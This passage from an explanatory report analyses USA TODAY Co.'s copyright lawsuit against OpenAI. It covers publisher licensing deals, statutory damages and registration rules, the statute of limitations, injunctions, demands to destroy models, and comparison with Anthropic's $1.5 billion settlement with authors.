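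Publishers can also join marketplaces that pay them when their work is used. ProRata, a startup that puts AI search tools on publishers' websites, gives half of the revenue from each answer to the publishers whose work the answer drew on. If an answer earned two cents from advertising and a local paper supplied 30% of it, the paper would get 0.3 cents. The paper would need ten million such answers to earn $30,000, which is less than a reporter's salary in most American cities.

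Perplexity set aside $42.5 million in 2025 for publishers in its Comet Plus subscription program. An equal split among 1,500 titles would give each about $28,000. But Perplexity said it would pay based on how often its users and software used each outlet's articles, so well-known national brands would probably get most of the money.

Collective licensing could help more, because an AI company could buy rights from thousands of publishers in one contract. The RSL Collective, a nonprofit launched in September 2025, plans to offer such a license and divide the proceeds. It has about 1,500 media members, including USA TODAY. When its co-founder spoke to the Reuters Institute, the members were still reviewing the plan and licensing had not begun.

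Publishers have had trouble negotiating as a group. CJR reported that an early American attempt by IAC, the owner of the publisher Dotdash Meredith, collapsed because of conflicting business incentives. Dotdash Meredith then signed its own deal with OpenAI. Large publishers may gain less from a group than small ones because they can already get meetings with AI companies. American antitrust law also limits competitors' ability to agree on a price.

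A newer coalition, SPUR, avoids some of these problems by working on common technical and licensing standards while leaving members free to make their own deals. Its founders include the BBC, the *Financial Times* and the Guardian, and the *Times* joined in October (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

Even publishers that negotiate together may not get a contract. Almost all of Denmark's news publishers negotiate through one organization, DPCMO. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI did not dispute training on Danish articles but refused to pay for them. DPCMO says OpenAI also declined to join talks with a government-appointed mediator. In February 2026, DPCMO announced that it was taking OpenAI to court.

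USA TODAY Co.'s contracts with Perplexity and Meta cover more than 200 local titles, which puts its small papers in a better position than independent ones. The company hasn't said how much of the money, if any, goes to the local papers' newsrooms.

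## Damages, time limits and court orders

If USA TODAY Co. defeats OpenAI's fair use defense, copyright law lets it claim a fixed sum for each work instead of proving that it lost $250 million. The total would then depend on how many works the company registered in time, and on whether the court counts each article as a work or only each newspaper issue. The company sued almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, so OpenAI will probably argue that some of the claims are too old.

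### Two ways to measure damages

Chapter 5 of the Copyright Act, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, lets a copyright owner recover either its actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the copying, or statutory damages, which are an amount for each infringed work within a range set by Congress. The owner can choose at any time before final judgment, so USA TODAY Co. can first see how well its evidence proves its losses.

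The most obvious loss is the license fee that OpenAI never paid. In *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), the Second Circuit held that a designer whose eyewear appeared in a Gap advertisement without his permission could recover a reasonable fee for the use. He wanted $2.5 million, but his evidence included a magazine's payment of just $50. USA TODAY Co. has better evidence of what its work is worth because it has sold licenses to Perplexity, Microsoft and Meta. Still, if OpenAI had paid $5 million a year, the top of the range it reportedly offered news organizations in 2024, seven years of fees would total only $35 million.

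To claim OpenAI's profits, USA TODAY Co. would have to prove only OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI would then have to prove its costs and how much of the money came from something other than the articles. But the court in *On Davis* also held that the revenue must have a reasonable connection to the infringement, so the designer couldn't rely on Gap's total sales. If pages from usatoday.com made up about 0.1% of GPT-3's training text, OpenAI could argue that they account for an equally small share of its profits. There may also be no profits to claim if OpenAI spent more than it earned.

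Statutory damages avoid these problems. The table shows the ranges, including the separate one for removed credits, and what it would take to reach $250 million under each.

| Type of violation | Amount | Number needed for $250 million |
|---|---|---:|
| Infringement, at the minimum | $750 per work | 333,334 |
| Infringement, at the ordinary maximum | $30,000 per work | 8,334 |
| Willful infringement, at the maximum | $150,000 per work | 1,667 |
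| Removed credits, at the minimum | $2,500 per violation | 100,000 |
| Removed credits, at the maximum | $25,000 per violation | 10,000 |

At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, the company would need about 333,000 works to reach $250 million, which is consistent with its allegation that OpenAI copied hundreds of thousands of articles. It may have calculated the figure this way, but it hasn't publicly explained it.

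An owner gets one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it. If OpenAI used the same *Detroit Free Press* article to train GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5.6, the publisher would get one award for that article.

In *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998), the Supreme Court held that either side can insist on a jury to decide the amount within the range. The defendant, a television station owner, had asked for a jury, but the judge set the award at $20,000 for each of 440 episodes, or $8.8 million. At the retrial, the jury awarded $72,000 for each, or about $31.7 million.

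To get more than $30,000 per work, USA TODAY Co. would have to prove that OpenAI infringed willfully, meaning it knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. Local newspapers that sued OpenAI in 2026 call its willfulness "beyond dispute" and cite the House of Lords statement. But a company can know that a text is copyrighted and still believe that using it is fair. Two federal judges have found training on books to be fair use, so OpenAI could reasonably say that its belief wasn't reckless. It would have a harder time defending copies that it knew its retrieval system was giving to readers.

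The minimum falls to $200 for an infringer who had no reason to know it was infringing. That reduction is unlikely to help OpenAI, because the law generally rules it out when the published copies carried a copyright notice.

Damages for removing credits could also be large. The Intercept's *Intercept v. OpenAI Complaint Filed* (2024) asks for at least $2,500 per violation. If each of the 83,266 WebText entries from usatoday.com were a violation, the minimum would be about $208 million. But to win this claim, USA TODAY Co. would have to prove OpenAI's intent, and recent court decisions on intent have favored defendants.

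### Why the registration date matters

Registration affects whether a publisher can sue, and its date affects whether the publisher can recover statutory damages and attorney's fees. Under section 412 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, a copyright owner can't recover either for infringement that began before registration, unless it registered the work within three months of publication. According to a House report, Congress added the three-month period because people may copy newsworthy material almost as soon as it appears.

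Suppose the *Arizona Republic* published an article about a water dispute on May 1, 2017, and OpenAI copied it in 2019. If USA TODAY Co. had registered the article by the end of July 2017, it could claim statutory damages. If it had registered the article in September 2026 to prepare for the lawsuit, it could still sue, but could seek only its actual loss, OpenAI's profits and a court order. The loss on one old article might be a few dollars.

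An owner who registers late might get statutory damages for copying done after registration, but courts have been reluctant to allow this. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), a clothing company went on using copied tags after the owner registered the design. The appeals court in California refused statutory damages because the later copying continued the earlier copying. OpenAI could argue that training one model after another is a single continuing activity. USA TODAY Co. would answer that collecting new data for a new model years later is a separate decision to copy.

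### How newspapers register

Registering every article separately would be impractical for a daily newspaper, so the Copyright Office lets a paper register a month of issues in one application for $95. Registering all 19 papers for a year costs $21,660, or $1,140 each. Any paper that did not register may have given up a large claim to save that small amount.

The registration also covers the individual articles in an issue, but only if the publisher fully owns them and first published them there. This excludes Associated Press stories and much freelance work. It could also exclude articles that appeared online first, because registering a collection doesn't cover material the publisher had already published elsewhere, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Group Registration of Updates to a News Website* (2024). If the *Tennessean* posted a story on Monday night and printed it on Tuesday,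 OpenAI could argue that registering Tuesday's paper did not cover the story. USA TODAY Co. might then need to determine when hundreds of thousands of articles were first published.

Until July 2024, publishers had no practical way to register their websites. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group, said publishers would have had to submit a complete copy of the site for every day. The Copyright Office now lets them register a month of updates for $95. For each day with updates, the publisher sends a PDF of the home page, or its first 25 pages if the page keeps loading as a reader scrolls. The home page won't contain the full text of most articles, so the publisher has to keep its own copies in case it needs to prove what the articles said.

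Each update must be a work made for hire, such as one the publisher's employees created as part of their jobs. A group needs at least two updates, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Help* page. In August 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) relaxed its definition of a news website, which must now cover a variety of subjects instead of "all subjects and activities". This change helps specialized sites more than it helps the *Courier Journal*.

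The website registration option became available too late for most of the articles used to train OpenAI's early models. For a story from 2017, USA TODAY Co. will probably have to rely on registration of the printed paper, and a story that appeared only online may have no timely registration. The company has a stronger position on articles published since mid-2024, including any in the GPT-5.6 exhibit, if it has used the new option to register them.

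### Whether an article or an issue is one work

Under the Copyright Act, "all the parts of a compilation" count as one work for statutory damages. A newspaper issue is a compilation because its editors select and arrange many articles. If Stein, or whichever judge gets the case, applied the rule to whole issues, OpenAI would owe the same single award for copying one article from an 80-article issue of the *Indianapolis Star* as for copying all 80.

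The Second Circuit applied this rule strictly in *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010). Two songwriters had released their music on two albums, and the defendants sold copies online, including individual songs. The songwriters wanted an award for each song. Some other appeals courts would have asked whether each song had its own economic value, but the Second Circuit found no such exception in the statute. It held that the songwriters had issued the songs as albums, so they got two awards, totaling $2,400.

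In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), the same court allowed an award for each song because the record companies had sold the songs individually as well as on albums. The court therefore looks at how the owner released the work, even if the infringer split it up.

Newspapers publish articles both together and separately. A printed *Des Moines Register* is a unit, like an album, but each story on the paper's website has its own address, and a reader can open it from a search engine without seeing the rest. OpenAI collected individual web pages, many because a Reddit user had linked to them, which looks more like *MP3tunes*. OpenAI could respond that the papers sell subscriptions to everything they publish and rarely sell a single article, whereas the record companies in that case sold single songs.

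The reasoning in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001) also helps the publishers, although newspapers lost that case and it wasn't about damages. Freelancers objected when the *Times* and other publishers put their articles into electronic databases. The defendants argued that the databases merely reproduced their issues in another form. The Supreme Court disagreed because database users got each article on its own, without the pages around it.

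The Copyright Office's position partly supports OpenAI. When the Office created the website option, it said that an owner who registers a website as a compilation can get only one statutory award for infringement of the whole. Publishers and record companies asked it to adopt the economic-value test, and it refused. *US Copyright Office proposes to create new copyright group registration option*, by the law firm Steptoe, interprets the proposal as limiting each collection to $150,000 per infringer. But the Office's view doesn't bind courts, and under the Second Circuit's test the form of registration matters less than how the publisher released the articles.

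In September, the five news plaintiffs asked Stein to rule that statutory damages are counted per article, PPC Land reported. They repeated the argument in their October brief, according to PayAuthors. His ruling on this question could affect the value of USA TODAY Co.'s suit more than any other issue in those motions except fair use.

If all 19 papers had published every day for seven years, they would have produced 19 × 365 × 7, or 48,545, issues. The real number would be lower, since *USA TODAY* doesn't print on weekends.

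| Works counted | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 333,334 articles | $250 million | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| 48,545 issues | $36.4 million | $1.46 billion | $7.3 billion |

Counting issues instead of articles cuts the minimum by 85%. The company could still recover $250 million with an average award of about $5,150 per issue, well below the ordinary maximum, but it would have to persuade a jury to award that much. If each article counted separately, it would be entitled to $250 million just by proving that OpenAI infringed 333,334 articles with timely registrations.

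The largest totals are unrealistic. The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits statutory awards that are wildly out of proportion to the offense, and a judge would almost certainly reduce a $50 billion award to a company worth less than $1 billion.

### The three-year limit

A copyright owner must sue within three years after its claim "accrued". USA TODAY Co. sued on October 8, 2026, so a claim over anything it should have known about before October 8, 2023 may be too late. OpenAI had built WebText and released GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by then.

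In the Second Circuit, the time limit for a copyright claim runs from when the owner discovered the infringement, or should have discovered it with reasonable care. The Supreme Court held in *Warner Chappell v. Nealy* (2024) that an owner whose claim is timely under this discovery rule can recover damages no matter how long ago the infringement happened. But the Court only assumed that the rule was correct, and three justices doubted it. If the Court rejected the rule, the early claims against OpenAI would be at serious risk of being dismissed as too late.

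OpenAI has already tried the time-limit defense against the *Times* and the *Daily News* group. It argued that they should have known by 2020 that it was training on their work, partly because the *Times* reported in November of that year that GPT-3 had learned from nearly a trillion words of online text. Stein refused to dismiss the claims in his April 2025 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, reasoning that an article about training on the internet in general did not show that OpenAI had copied the *Times*'s articles.

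Stein relied on several rules that would also help USA TODAY Co. OpenAI has to prove that a publisher knew or should have known about the alleged infringement. A publisher has no general duty to police the internet, and a large, sophisticated one gets as much time to sue as anyone else. Stein also allowed OpenAI to raise the time limit again if the evidence showed that the publishers had found out earlier.

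The dates are much worse for USA TODAY Co. than for the *Times*. OpenAI had to show that the *Times* should have known by December 27, 2020, and Stein pointed out that OpenAI became a household name only when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. For USA TODAY Co., the equivalent date is October 8, 2023, when ChatGPT had been famous for ten months. OpenAI had announced its training crawler that August and told websites how to block it. If any of the 19 papers blocked the crawler before October 8, OpenAI will cite that as proof that the company knew.

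The publishers could answer that they blocked the crawler because they were worried about future copying, which doesn't show they knew about past copying. OpenAI had refused to describe GPT-4's training data, so the publishers could hardly have known which of their articles were in it. This argument is good for GPT-4 but weaker for WebText, because OpenAI's list of the most common domains in that collection had been public for years. A judge may well decide that the oldest claims need a trial on what USA TODAY Co. knew and when.

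Claims over newer copying are less likely to be barred by the time limit. In *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), a screenwriter's daughter sued in 2009 over *Raging Bull*, a 1980 film. The Supreme Court explained that each infringing act starts its own three-year clock, so she could sue over the studio's recent copies. If OpenAI made new copies of the publishers' articles to train a model in 2025, the claim over those copies should be timely even if USA TODAY Co. knew about GPT-3 all along. The same is true of any article that GPT-5.6 fetched in 2026. Stein didn't need to decide this in April 2025, because he let the older claims go ahead under the discovery rule.

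The law is less clear when OpenAI reuses old data. Keeping a file from 2019 is probably not a new act of copying, but duplicating it on new machines to train another model probably is. Running an old model would count as new copying only if the model's weights contain the articles or its answers reproduce them.

USA TODAY Co. can receive only one award per work, so the time limit may reduce its damages less than it seems to. If OpenAI copied an article in 2019 and again in 2025, the maximum award is $150,000 whether or not the 2019 copying counts. The limit would matter most for articles that OpenAI used only in its early models. The company's most specific public evidence about training, the 83,266 WebText entries, concerns those models.

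### Orders to stop copying

A judge may order an infringer to stop but doesn't have to. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court required anyone seeking a permanent injunction to show that:

- it has suffered harm that can't be undone;
- money would not make up for that harm;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favors an order;
- an order would not harm the public interest.

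The Second Circuit applied the same approach to copyright in *Salinger v. Colting* (2010), a case about an unauthorized sequel to *The Catcher in the Rye*. Judges in Manhattan therefore can't assume that infringement causes irreparable harm.

USA TODAY Co.'s licensing contracts would weaken its position here. If the company lets Meta and Microsoft use its articles for a fee, OpenAI can argue that a fee from OpenAI would be enough too. The company's best reply is that nobody can reliably count the readers it loses or calculate how their loss will affect a paper over ten years.

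The company would have the best chance of winning a narrow order. A judge could forbid ChatGPT from reproducing substantial parts of the 19 papers' articles, or make OpenAI leave those papers out of future training data. Either order would affect users very little. Judges have sometimes extended such orders to works that weren't part of the lawsuit, which matters here because newspapers publish new work every day. A request to shut down ChatGPT would easily fail on public interest grounds because ChatGPT has a billion users.

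In *Tasini*, the Supreme Court said the freelancers' victory didn't mean a court had to order their articles removed from the databases, and suggested that the parties could agree on a license instead. Stein could take a similar view and make OpenAI pay for continued use.

### Destroying a model

USA TODAY Co. is demanding the destruction of GPT models. The nine newspapers that sued in November 2025 want the same, and so did the *Times* in its original complaint, according to The Decoder.

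As part of a final judgment, the Copyright Act lets a court order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of the equipment used to make them, such as plates, molds and film negatives. To get such an order against a model, the publishers would have to convince a judge either that its weights are a copy of their articles or that the model is equipment for making copies, like a printing plate. The second argument is more promising if the model can be made to reproduce a particular article, but a language model, unlike a printing plate, also has many lawful uses.

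OpenAI could fairly easily delete the articles from its training collections, but removing them from a finished model would be harder because training spreads each article's effect across billions of weights, which also encode everything else the model learned. Researchers have methods for removing particular text from a model, but they can't yet guarantee that it is gone. To comply fully, OpenAI would probably have to delete the weights and train again without the 19 papers.

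Destroying the models would be a strange remedy for text that made up perhaps a thousandth of GPT-3's training data. By the time of a final judgment, OpenAI may have stopped using most of the models in the lawsuit, so destroying them would cost it little and barely help the newspapers. An order covering its current models would be so expensive that OpenAI might agree to a very large settlement to avoid it, so the demand may be most useful to the publishers as a bargaining tool.

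As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a US court ordering a company to destroy a generative AI model for copyright infringement. The closest examples come from privacy law. In 2022, a federal court ordered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms it had built with data collected from children without their parents' consent. But WW had agreed to the order, and its algorithms were far less valuable than ChatGPT's models.

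### Anthropic's settlement with authors

The obvious benchmark for newspapers is Anthropic's September 2025 agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion. It covered about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 per book before legal fees. That is four times the statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum.

At $3,000 each, 333,334 articles would come to $1 billion, and 48,545 issues to about $146 million. At the same price, the 83,266 WebText entries would come to $249.8 million, very close to what USA TODAY Co. is seeking. This is probably a coincidence, because those entries come from only one of the 19 papers and not all of them are articles that the company owns.

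Anthropic paid $3,000 a book to avoid a trial over its pirated copies, not for the right to train on the books. Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use but that the pirated copies were not. At the statutory maximum, a jury could have awarded about $72 billion.

USA TODAY Co. hasn't won any ruling like that, and most of its articles were on public web pages. The book authors' case against OpenAI is a closer parallel. In October 2025, Stein refused to strike their claims that OpenAI had downloaded books from pirate libraries (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Can’t Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit*, 2025).

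The Anthropic settlement also avoided most of the problems with registration and counting, because it covered only books with timely registrations and nobody disputes that a novel is one work. News articles are also much shorter than books. If an 80,000-word book is worth $3,000, a 750-word article at the same rate per word is worth about $28, and 333,334 of them would be worth $9.4 million. Statutory damages don't depend on length, but a jury choosing a figure between $750 and $30,000 might consider it.

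Some copyright owners thought even $3,000 a book was too little. Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026) reported that the publisher of *Chicken Soup for the Soul* had opted out of the settlement and sued Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies. The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but let it keep its models.
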